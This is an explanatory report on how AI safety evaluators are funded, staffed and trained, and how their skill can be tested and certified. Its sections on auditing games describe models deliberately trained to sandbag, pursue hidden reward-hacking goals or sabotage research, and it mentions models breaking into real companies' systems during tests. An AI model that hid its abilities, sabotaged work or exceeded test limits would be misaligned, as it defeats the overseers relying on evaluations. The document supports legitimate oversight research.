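Developers do not publish their budgets for safety evaluation, and they disclose little about headcount. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time researchers and engineers worked on their technical safety teams. Only Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but not their sizes.

Z.ai had answered "20~30" to the same question in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition. That answer covered three teams, including one for post-training (the later stages of training, which shape how a model behaves). The later answer covered only a "Safety Center", so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that Z.ai cut staff. Headcounts are hard to compare even within one company. They also include work other than evaluation, since Z.ai's Safety Center builds filters and works on preventing jailbreaks.

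OpenAI told the institute about a much larger sum from its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which committed in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion within 12 months. One core area, "AI resilience", includes support for independent testing. The commitment doesn't show how much OpenAI spends on its own evaluators.

External evaluators disclose more. METR lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, not counting its leaders and policy staff. An older, undated job advert, METR's *Senior Software Engineer*, put the whole team at about 20. The only available budget figure is about $8.2 million for 2025, from Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in a charity database. METR must now be spending considerably more, because its job adverts offered technical staff a base salary of at least $285,548 (METR, 2026), and 25 people on that salary would cost $7.1 million before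 benefits and other staff's pay.

FAR.AI, an independent research group, secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Funding totals are harder to find for Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. In November 2026 it described a pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators followed training, evaluations and internal deployment for four months, or up to 24 person-months of work.

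The best figures on money and staff are for government institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. HM Treasury promised it another £120 million in October, without saying over how many years (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is far smaller. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that it had about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, counting a $10 million appropriation and part of a loan. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) sets out a request to raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. IFP thinks $28 million would pay for little more than a minimal version of the center, and that it needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration's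 AI Action Plan assigns to it. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on this work as the UK does, it would spend $850 million.

IFP's costing assumes about $350,000 a year for each employee, including overheads. It adds 10% for other overheads, and on top of that 10% for contracts and 8% for computing. On those assumptions, $15 million pays for about 33 people, and most of any increase would go on hiring more.

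Computing looks cheap in such budgets partly because developers often supply it. METR uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gives usage credits to all its outside assessors as needed. OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide up to £200 million in credits to a new British laboratory for detecting biological threats, twice what the government is contributing. A small evaluator can therefore run far more tests than its budget alone would cover, as long as developers keep providing access.

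### How people learn the work

Evaluators learn much of their trade on the job, and employers hire them mainly for other skills. METR advertises for technical staff who can carry out machine-learning research and build reliable software. For an infrastructure engineer, it requires eight years' experience with cloud systems and lists familiarity with AI safety only as "nice to have". In spring 2026 METR took on some of its contractors full-time and recruited researchers from top PhD programmes, whom it teaches the parts of the job that their research training didn't cover.

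What evaluators learn on the job is hard to teach in a course. Engineers at Apollo Research run a set of evaluations every couple of weeks on models from the major developers, and in its job advert Apollo promises them an intuition for how models behave "that almost no one else has". The claim is meant to attract applicants, but it is probably true. A newcomer can practise at home with free software and public models, but can't easily see an unreleased model with its refusals removed, or find out months later that a confident conclusion was wrong. Only the few organisations that already have access to such models can teach this.

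Several programmes try to bring more people into the field. MATS pairs trainees with experienced researchers for a few months, and ARENA is an intensive course in machine-learning engineering that includes model evaluations. Apart Research, which works remotely, starts with weekend hackathons in which teams attempt a research project. It then selects promising participants and supports them through two further stages, a "Studio" and a fellowship. Its former participants have gone on to METR and have founded organisations such as Geodesic Research and Asymmetric Security. These are selected successes, and judging how well the route works would require knowing how many people started.

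Apart's main limit is money. It could not support all its qualified applicants, and it estimated that $80,000 to $100,000 would let it make key hires for 2026. That is about a third of the lowest base salary METR offers to one member of technical staff. The early stages of training are cheap to expand, but expanding them would soon produce more trainees than METR, Apollo and a few others could supervise on real models.

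Employers do most of the assessing. According to METR's *Careers*, applicants may face a coding test, take-home tasks, technical interviews and a paid trial of about two days in the office. This is a serious test of ability, and it resembles the actual work more closely than a written exam would. But METR keeps the result, so a candidate who does well and goes elsewhere has no record of it to show another employer.

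### Competition for the same people

The richest developers set the market rate for evaluators. METR advertises base salaries of up to $503,116, with more for exceptional researchers. It describes its base pay as competitive with the leading AI companies, but it cannot offer shares. Elizabeth Barnes wrote as head of METR, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that fundraising limits its recruiting to some degree, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering".

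If every employer has to match higher pay, the extra money buys no extra work. A $10 million payroll covers 35 people at the bottom of METR's pay range and 20 at the top. When a developer bids up salaries, an evaluator with fixed funding has to shrink or accept less experienced staff, even if none of its own people leave.

Public bodies can pay even less. IFP's costing uses $195,200 as a typical federal salary for a technical expert, which is the top of the ordinary pay scale and about a third below METR's minimum. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that testing experts are especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in industry, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He hoped to attract them for limited "tours of duty".

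Britain has partly solved this problem with extra pay and exceptions to the usual recruitment rules. The AI Security Institute's job advert *Cyber Security Researcher* offers packages of £85,000 to £135,000, roughly half of which is an allowance for technical talent on top of the civil-service salary. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) quotes Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, as saying that the recruitment exceptions let it compete for "globally sought-after talent". The pay is still far below METR's, so money cannot be the only thing attracting people to the institute.

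Some people do move from rich developers to public bodies. Leung used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, led alignment work at OpenAI. All of them are senior and could perhaps afford the drop in pay, so engineers early in their careers may not make the same move.

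Demand from developers can also increase the supply. When Apollo Research (2026) became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, it cited quickly growing demand for its research and evaluations. At the same time it set up a separate team to build products for monitoring AI agents, and that team will need many of the same engineers. There are no good public data on where evaluators come from and where they go, so any account of how smaller developers fare is largely guesswork.

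### The argument from investment to practice

The case that money explains the differences between developers can be set out in four steps:

1. Developers invest very different amounts in evaluation capacity.
2. Investment buys skill.
3. Skill produces better evaluations.
4. So unequal investment explains unequal practice.

All three premises could be true even if investment explained only a tenth of the difference and leaders' priorities or the law explained the rest. The conclusion therefore requires a fourth premise, that no other difference between the companies matters as much as investment.

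The first premise is very likely true, but nobody outside the companies can quantify it. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, whereas OpenAI listed eight safety subteams and projects. OpenAI's list doesn't show how large those subteams and projects are, however, and without budgets or headcounts, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic spends twice as much as Meta or half as much.

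xAI seems at first to be a counterexample to the whole argument, since it is very well funded and got a D- for risk assessment. It refutes the cruder claim that rich companies test well. The argument itself is about investment in evaluation, and xAI appears to have made little. What the case does is push the question back a step. If xAI could have paid for a large team and did not, the lack of a team explains the thin testing, but a decision by its leaders explains the lack of a team.

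The two government institutes provide the best evidence for the second premise, because their budgets are public. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The developers' documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found, as one would expect if more funding led to more skill.

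The institutes also differ in ways that a sixfold increase in funding would not fix. Transformer reports that CAISI's technical talent is widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington, but that the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments in June. A lack of published findings is therefore not evidence that the team found little. The center has also been badly disrupted. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became its head, and Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that his successor resigned after three months. By November the center still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had been renamed CAISSI, and its officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

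METR, with a few dozen staff, found that Anthropic, a much richer company, had not adequately supported its claim about the risk from automated research. This suggests a more precise version of the premise, in which high pay per person may buy good judgement, while a large total budget buys breadth, meaning more kinds of risk, more models and more repetitions. Good judgement is harder to acquire quickly than breadth, and neither lasts without upkeep. IFP expects that tests, once built, can run for many years without major updates, but this seems optimistic because AISI's judgement about internet access went out of date as models improved.

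The third premise is nearly true by the definition of evaluation skill. More skilled teams will produce better evaluations on average, provided they have access, enough time and permission to report what they find. SecureBio's experts could not do 20 days' work on OpenAI's Astra model in four, and better-paid experts could not have done so either.

### Rival explanations

Leaders' priorities explain some cases better than money does, but either could explain Mistral's low grade, which put it last of the nine companies. The Future of Life Institute says that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks from advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them. Leaders who think this way have little reason to pay for evaluators. Mistral also has much less money than the American companies.

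Mistral, the worst-graded company, is based in the European Union, which regulates AI safety more strictly than most of the world. Its grade counts against the simple view that stricter law leads to better safety grades. But EU rules on AI models also apply to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, including Mistral's American rivals, so the rules cannot easily explain why Mistral does worse. The Index also described European compliance deadlines as still approaching, so it is too early to conclude that the law has failed.

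Time pressure affects both rich and poor developers, and perhaps rich ones more, because they race each other to release the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, and some made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Competition, rather than a shortage of evaluators, explains why companies with so many resources are retreating from these pledges.

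Failure to answer the institute's survey is the explanation hardest to separate from the evidence. The four companies that did not answer, listed in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), also have the four lowest overall scores. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the five that answered would take the top five places only once in 126 times by chance. Companies with little to report may prefer not to answer, and companies that don't answer may get lower grades because outsiders can't see their practices. Both are probably happening. The link is weaker for risk assessment alone, where xAI, which did not answer, scored slightly higher than Z.ai, which did.

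Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth in the Index may be partly due to answering the institute's survey. The institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework and with rewarding outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe, and these changes may well reflect new investment. But Meta also answered the 2026 survey, having not answered the December 2025 one. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and fell from fourth place to seventh over the same months. Answering the survey is itself one of the Index's indicators, and the answers give reviewers evidence for others.

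The change in rank also makes Meta's improvement look bigger than it was. In the winter, Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all had a D overall, so small differences decided their order. Meta then rose to D+, and xAI fell to F. Better disclosure could produce a rise of a third of a grade, so the rise is little evidence that Meta's evaluators became more skilled.

On this evidence, investment looks necessary for good evaluation but not sufficient. A developer can't test five areas of risk thoroughly without paying for biologists, security testers and engineers. Among companies that can afford such a team, though, differences in evaluation probably depend less on budget size than on whether they choose to have one and let it delay a release or publish an awkward result.

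### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful figures would be how many staff and hours each developer devotes to safety evaluation for each major model, using one definition of an evaluator. Z.ai's two answers show why the definition matters. These figures would settle the first premise, and knowing when they changed would help assess the rest. If money is the main cause, evaluations should improve some months after a company expands its team, once the new staff have learned the work. If leaders' priorities are the main cause, practice should change soon after a new chief executive or a new policy, even if the budget stays the same.

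The other explanations lead to different predictions. If time pressure explains the differences, the same staff at the same company should do worse work on hurried releases than on slow ones. If legal duties explain them, practice should change around the date a duty takes effect, at every company it covers, rich or poor. If companies get low grades because they leave testing unpublished, inspectors who see a company's confidential tests should find them much better than its published record suggests.

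Changes in public funding offer something close to an experiment on whether money improves skill. AISI is about to get £120 million more. In Washington, a bill would give the US center $20 million a year, though its sponsor thinks the center needs closer to $100 million. Giving both institutes the same set of problems with known answers, before and after any new money arrives, would show how much the money improved their skill and how quickly. Giving developers' teams the same problems, with equal time and access, would show whether xAI's evaluators are less able than OpenAI's or have less scope to do the work.

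Even if every budget were public, a single comparison of budgets with grades would reveal little about why the grades differ. There are nine companies and at least five possible explanations, and the richest companies also tend to disclose the most. Several years of figures for the same companies would be much more informative.

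## How an evaluator's skill can be measured

Testing evaluators on problems with known answers is difficult because nobody knows the answers for a real model. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, and nobody makes one. The evaluator may have been right, or the model may have had the ability and nobody dangerous tried to use it. Developers have the same doubt about their own work. Anthropic expresses it in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post about searching models for hidden bad behaviour: "Did our audit catch everything?"

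An examiner can measure an evaluator's skill by planting a flaw in a model, by having several evaluators measure the same thing, or by comparing the evaluator's judgement with that of experts. A good test should be reliable, so that the same evaluator would get a similar score on another day. The score should predict how well the evaluator does on real models, and tricks that are useless in real work should not raise it. The test should also stay useful for long enough to justify the effort of building it.

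### Planted flaws

In a seeded-fault test, an examiner trains a known flaw into a model and evaluators try to find it. Researchers usually call these tests auditing games, although the "auditors" test the model rather than check a developer's compliance. Most later games build on one that Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret goal, a kind of reward hacking (getting high scores in ways the developer did not intend), and asked research teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three of the four teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

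Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but a 95% interval for the success rate of such teams runs from about 19% to 99%. The game also didn't test the teams on models without a secret goal, so it couldn't show whether a successful team would have wrongly reported one.

Sensitivity and specificity measure an evaluator's two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity is the share of flawed models that the evaluator flags, and specificity is the share of clean models that it leaves unflagged. Suppose an evaluator flags 70% of models with planted flaws and 20% of clean models, so its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 80%. If one model in ten is flawed, then out of 1,000 models the evaluator flags 70 of the 100 flawed ones and 180 of the 900 clean ones. Only 70 of the 250 flagged models, or 28%, are actually flawed. Of the 750 unflagged models, 720, or 96%, are clean, but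 90% of all the models were clean to begin with.

If half the models were flawed, 78% of the same evaluator's alarms would be correct, with no change in skill. Examiners should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately, because the share of correct alarms depends on the mix of models they chose. When flaws are rare, avoiding false alarms raises that share more than finding extra flaws does. With one flawed model in ten, perfect sensitivity would raise it only from 28% to 36%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5% would raise it to 61%.

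*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that included clean models, on which the evaluators did badly. Researchers mostly from AISI and FAR.AI split into two teams. One team prepared five models: two that hid their abilities during tests (sandbagging) and three clean ones, of which two had harmless quirks. The other team, of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and suspected all three clean models, so it classified only one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

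The team also stated a probability for each model, which allows a stricter test. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, where a flawed model counts as 1 and a clean one as 0. Lower is better, and an evaluator who always says 50% scores 0.25. The team scored about 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, so it was confident as well as wrong. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence. The rules encouraged this, since a clear win required giving every sandbagger a probability of at least 90%. Scoring the stated probabilities directly would remove that temptation and also test whether evaluators qualify their conclusions properly, as they are supposed to.

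Taylor and colleagues think the team would probably have classified two more models correctly with more time. A team's result in a game depends on its skill, tools and time, so an examiner who wants to compare skill has to give every team the same tools and time.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two clean ones. One Anthropic researcher, who does the company's real pre-release checks, sorted all five correctly within two hours. An AI agent had already tested the models, but its report and scores exposed only one saboteur. The researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts that the agent had rated most worrying.

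This doesn't show that Anthropic's researcher is more skilled than the team that failed. The saboteurs didn't try to hide, whereas the sandbagging models came from people trying to fool the evaluators.

AuditBench shows how much an evaluator's score depends on the difficulty of the models being tested. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret loyalty to one country. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools and make ten guesses about the planted behaviour at the end of each investigation. The agent succeeded on average 51% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22% of the time on the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained the models to have them and to deny them. An evaluator's score on planted flaws therefore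 means little unless other evaluators have tried the same models.

Good tools did not guarantee good results either. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often left a useful tool unused, followed false leads, or had the right evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis.

Making such a test reliable takes many models. Twenty flawed ones of similar difficulty would be enough to screen out weak evaluators. With a pass mark of 15, about 99% of evaluators who find nine flaws in ten would pass, but only 2% of those who find half. Precise scores would take far more models, about 80 flawed ones to measure a sensitivity of 70% to within ten points and about 60 clean ones to measure a specificity of 80% with the same precision. The team hunting for sandbaggers spent 48 person-hours per model, and at that pace 140 models would take one person more than three years. At the Anthropic researcher's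 pace they would take 56 hours, but that pace was possible only because the flaws were easy to find.

Each game also works only once per person, because players learn the answer. Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results, and has turned to AI agents, which researchers can restart from the same point as often as they like. One agent solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Agents sometimes fail where a person wouldn't, for instance by losing track of a long investigation, so their scores are a poor substitute for human ones. The scores could still help researchers judge how hard a new game is before people play it.

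Players can cheat by detecting traces of the examiner's work instead of the flaw itself. The clean models with harmless quirks guard against this, since signs of extra training no longer identify a flawed model. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tested an AI auditor on medical models with planted flaws. To prevent cheating, the researchers made sure that flawed and clean models answered in the same form. They also kept every query and checked for attempts to look inside the software.

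It is unclear how well finding planted flaws predicts finding real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a deliberately trained flaw may be easier to find than one that emerges by accident. Taylor and colleagues point out that a planted flaw may also be harder to find if it was designed to fool evaluators.

A more basic problem is that these games plant the flaw in the model, while many of the failures of 2026 were in the test set-up. An examiner could plant flaws in the set-up too, for example by leaving a network route open or breaking an automatic grader, and see who notices before the first run. In the nearest published exercise, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors could hardly tell sabotaged safety research from honest research.

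### Proficiency tests

Chemistry laboratories check their measurements with proficiency tests. An organiser gives every laboratory the same thing to measure and compares each result with an assigned value. A common way to express the comparison is the z-score:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value, and σ is the standard deviation the organiser has set for the exercise. In AI, the measured quantity could be a model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks. If the assigned value is 40%, σ is 5 points, and a laboratory reports 27%, then z is (27 − 40) / 5, or −2.6.

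Under the international standard ISO 13528, a z-score of up to 2 in either direction is acceptable, according to *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry. A score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning of questionable performance, and one of 3 or more is unacceptable. The laboratory's score of −2.6 is therefore questionable. If the organiser had set σ at 10 points, the same result would have scored −1.3 and passed, so the test's strictness depends on σ.

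The assigned value is harder to settle for an AI model. The standard allows an organiser to take it from an independent source or from the participants' own results. Suppose the organiser uses the participants' results, and most participants elicit the model weakly and get about 40%. A more skilled laboratory that gets 56% would have a z-score of 3.2 and fail because it did better than the others. It would be safer for the organiser to set the value through a long, well-funded effort of its own, and to investigate high results before failing anyone.

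The z-score also doesn't account for the laboratory's own uncertainty. Eurachem describes the zeta score, which divides the same difference by the combined uncertainty of the two values, √(u(x)² + u(X)²). Suppose the laboratory that reported 27% gave a standard uncertainty of 9 points, which is about right for 25 tasks, and the assigned value has an uncertainty of 2 points. Zeta is then −1.4, which is acceptable. If the laboratory had claimed an uncertainty of only 2 points, zeta would be −4.6. Understating uncertainty therefore worsens the score, but a laboratory could pass every time by claiming a very large uncertainty, so an organiser needs both scores.

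Participants can cheat by comparing results before they report them, and an international protocol for chemistry laboratories, Thompson (2006), has a section on collusion and falsification. A laboratory can also take more care over a test than over its ordinary work, which an organiser could prevent by disguising the test as a normal job. Even a z-score of zero obtained honestly shows only that the laboratory measured well, and the laboratory could still draw a foolish conclusion from an accurate result.

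### The international joint tests

The closest thing to a proficiency test for AI evaluators is three joint exercises run by the network of government institutes. They were meant to compare methods, and no participant passed or failed.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint testing exercise in October and November 2024. Each tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model scored 96.4% in the US institute's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 89.9% in Singapore's. The institutes then shared their code and transcripts, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different software to extract its final answer. Singapore's corrected result was 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

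The American and British institutes had given margins of error of about half a point, far smaller than the 6.5 points that originally separated the United States and Singapore. Those margins covered random variation but not differences in set-up. A proficiency test would have revealed the problem. With an assigned value of 96% and a σ of 2 points, Singapore's z-score would have been about −3 before the correction and 0.1 after it.

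On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the US institute measured a score of 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3. This larger gap came from differences in prompting rather than mistakes. The US institute asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompts, while the others gave basic instructions.

An organiser therefore has to decide how much freedom to allow. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), as it is now called, advises evaluators always to score answers in the same way, but to let the purpose determine whether they fix the prompts and settings. A proficiency test with fixed prompts would show whether laboratories can carry out a procedure. Letting laboratories choose their own prompts would also test elicitation, so a nine-point gap between them would partly reflect the skill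 that the organiser wanted to measure.

The second exercise, in early 2025, covered ten languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* lists the lack of standardised grading rubrics as one limitation. Without a standard rubric, two laboratories can collect identical answers but score them differently.

The third exercise, later that year, tested AI agents, and grading was again a problem. Two AI graders disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time over whether an agent had behaved safely, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In most languages the AI graders were more lenient than the human ones. If an organiser relied on graders like these, marking errors could easily exceed the differences between the laboratories.

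In the cybersecurity part of *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), institutes ran two models on two sets of hacking tasks and varied the settings one at a time. Most of the changes barely altered the success rate, including rewording the prompt, removing one tool and doubling the amount of text the model could process. The choice of task set mattered most. Prompts had made a large difference on SQuAD2.0, so an organiser would need a trial run to find out which settings matter.

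Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made one of the two models perform worse. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, but it is Model F in AISI's summary of the same exercise, so one of them must be wrong.

Luck and faulty equipment would also cause differences between laboratories. On the easier task set, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, so two laboratories with identical set-ups would often get different results if they tried each task only once. Increasing the number of attempts from one to five reduced the uncertainty, but increasing it from five to ten hardly helped. The models also ran into bugs in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, and UK AISI warns that this may have led the institutes to underestimate the models' abilities.

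Methods for testing agents are still unsettled. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network plans further guidance, focused particularly on these methods.

### Tests of judgement

Interpretation is the hardest part of the job to examine, because there is often no correct number to compare with. An examiner can instead check whether a candidate judges as experts do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) attempts this for a related skill, telling good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. It was designed for AI models, but an examination of people would run into the same problems.

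Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals that an AI model had written. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched it on 60% of the pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match it on 77%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so Fable 5 did barely better than chance.

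Before discussion and filtering, the researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements made after discussion and with strong confidence. It reached 83% when Baig and colleagues also required a two-point gap, though that figure rests on fewer than 20 pairs. The estimate for the finished test, which also limits how often any one proposal appears, is the 77% already mentioned.

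Imperfect agreement among experts limits what even a perfect candidate could score. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each expert finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 77% of the time, p is about 0.87. A candidate who was right every time would still match the answer key on only 87% of the questions, because the key would be wrong on the rest. At 53% agreement, p is about 0.62, and the key would be nearly useless. The key may be less accurate than these estimates, because experts with similar training can agree by making the same mistakes.

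A pass mark of 90% would therefore make no sense on this test. A candidate who scored 90% would probably have learned the tastes of the people who wrote the answer key. When Baig and colleagues showed AI models examples of the researchers' past choices, some models often looked for the techniques that particular researchers liked.

In the researchers' discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one of them had misread the proposal, and 9% because one did not know about earlier work. An examination should penalise errors like these. Another 23% came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and 21% from weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently. Competent people can disagree about such things, so an examiner who marks one side wrong is testing whether candidates share the examiner's views.

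Leaving out the disputed questions, as TASTE does, makes the answer key more trustworthy but removes many of the cases where good judgement is most valuable. An examiner could keep some of them and mark the reasoning, for instance by giving credit for identifying the source of the disagreement. More time might also help. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong, an online forum, calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal (150 minutes for 15 proposals), which is very little for a considered opinion.

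A test closer to an evaluator's job would give candidates real results and have them explain what follows. Some questions of this kind have clear answers. For example, OpenAI's protein test for GPT-5.5 set its threshold for concern below the score expected from blind guessing, and a grader can check whether a candidate notices this. Such questions could be graded without a vote among experts, though they would cover only part of what good interpreters do.

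### Examinations, work samples, replication and later events

Written examinations are cheap to run, and two markers will usually agree on the grade. An examination can show that a candidate knows what a confidence interval is or why contamination matters. But lack of knowledge was seldom the problem in 2026, and no written examination would have exposed the fault at Irregular. Candidates can also memorise old questions or get answers from an AI model.

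In a work sample, the candidate does part of the real job, as in METR's two-day paid trial. It is hard to choose a task of the right difficulty. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 auditors tried to make an AI system fail in a specified way. On average, 4.0% of their attempts succeeded without an AI assistant and 14.2% with one. But 35 of the auditors never succeeded, so the task could not distinguish those who were nearly competent from those with very little skill.

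The assistant also helped some auditors much more than others. Thirty improved with it and six got worse, so candidates may rank quite differently depending on whether the examiner allows AI tools. Allowing them is probably better, because evaluators use them at work.

In replication, a second team repeats an evaluation to see whether it gets the same result. This has the advantage of checking real work. The institutes' mathematics scores show how it can expose a fault that neither team would have noticed alone. But teams can also agree because they share a mistake. Two developers that used Irregular's faulty test environment could have confirmed each other's scores without discovering that the environment was connected to the internet. The second team also needs the same access to the model as the first, and must finish before the developer replaces it.

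Some of an evaluator's judgments can be checked against later events. If an evaluator said in January that there was a 10% chance of users getting a model to do something dangerous by July, an examiner can check in July and, over many such forecasts, calculate a Brier score. This works poorly for catastrophes because they are rare. Suppose an evaluator clears ten models and puts the chance of a serious incident at 1% for each, when it is really 5%. The chance that nothing goes wrong is still about 60%, compared with 90% if the evaluator had been right. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of skill. It may also reflect the developer's safeguards, which can prevent harm that the model was able to cause.

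Researchers have tried few of these tests on professional evaluators, so the ratings below are rough judgements.

| Test | Reliability | Prediction of real performance | Ease of gaming | How soon it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Low unless there are dozens of models | Fair, if the flaws resemble real ones | Moderate | After one use per evaluator |
| Proficiency test | Good, with several attempts per task and a sound grader | Good for measurement, poor for interpretation | Easy if participants confer | When models solve nearly all the tasks |
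| Judgement test | Limited by how far experts agree | Unknown | Moderate, by learning the markers' tastes | As evidence changes experts' views |
| Written examination | High | Probably poor | Easy, especially with AI help | Within a year or so for questions about current models |
| Work sample | Moderate | Probably the best of the tests set by an examiner | Hard under supervision | As tools and models change |
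| Replication | Moderate | Checks real work directly | Hard, unless the teams share a supplier | Quickly, as developers replace models |
| Later events | Low, because serious incidents are rare | Measures it directly | Moderate, by making vague or safe forecasts | Never, but the results come late |

No single test measures everything well, and the best combination depends on the purpose. An employer choosing between two applicants can rely mainly on work samples. A government deciding whose judgment that a system is safe to trust needs to know how often an evaluator misses flaws and raises false alarms. Only tests with planted flaws can measure those rates with any precision.

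The result of any evaluation-skill test describes only the people who took it. Evaluation skill is mostly spread across a team, so an organisation's score could become out of date as soon as its only good statistician leaves, even if the test is still sound.

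## Certificates for people and accreditation for testing firms

Most people who rely on an evaluator cannot test the evaluator's skill themselves, so they look for a credential. Several kinds of credential, often with similar names, attest to quite different things.

### Certification and accreditation

In certification, a body attests that a person, product or management system meets a standard. In accreditation, a higher body attests that an organisation is competent to test, inspect or certify. An individual auditor can therefore hold a certificate issued by an accredited organisation.

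A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routine checks an organisation uses to run part of its work. In January 2025, Anthropic obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Eighteen months later, the company discovered that its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. The certificate may still have been right, because a management-system auditor checks whether a company has put someone in charge of risks, keeps records and corrects its mistakes. Anthropic did search its records and publish what it found. The auditor does not have to check the network connection in a hacking test.

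Certifying a management system also differs from testing a product, because a company with excellent procedures could still have a chatbot that gets its facts wrong. The British Standards Institution (BSI) certifies companies' management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, and in October 2026 it began testing finished applications, such as chatbots, for correct answers and toxic language, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

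### The chain of trust

A certificate is worth little if its issuer is incompetent. Desai (2026) asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" in the headline of an article in *Schellman CEO*. Desai has a commercial interest in the answer as the head of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and issued Anthropic's certificate.

In the usual system of accreditation and certification, committees at the international standards organisations ISO and IEC write a standard. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check certifiers and laboratories against it. The certifiers and laboratories then assess people, companies or products, and clients rely on the results. Accreditation bodies also assess one another under international arrangements, which helps certificates from one country gain acceptance in others.

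For example, ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reports that UKAS and its Dutch counterpart accredited BSI to certify AI management systems. A hospital buying software from a company that BSI has certified doesn't need to investigate BSI, because UKAS has done so. Accreditation bodies assess testing laboratories directly, with no certification body in between.

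Clients need to check the scope of an accreditation. UKAS (2024) accredited CSA Group Testing UK to certify people, but only "for a defined scope" set out in a separate schedule. A laboratory accredited to test chatbots for toxic language would not be accredited to test whether a model can find flaws in software.

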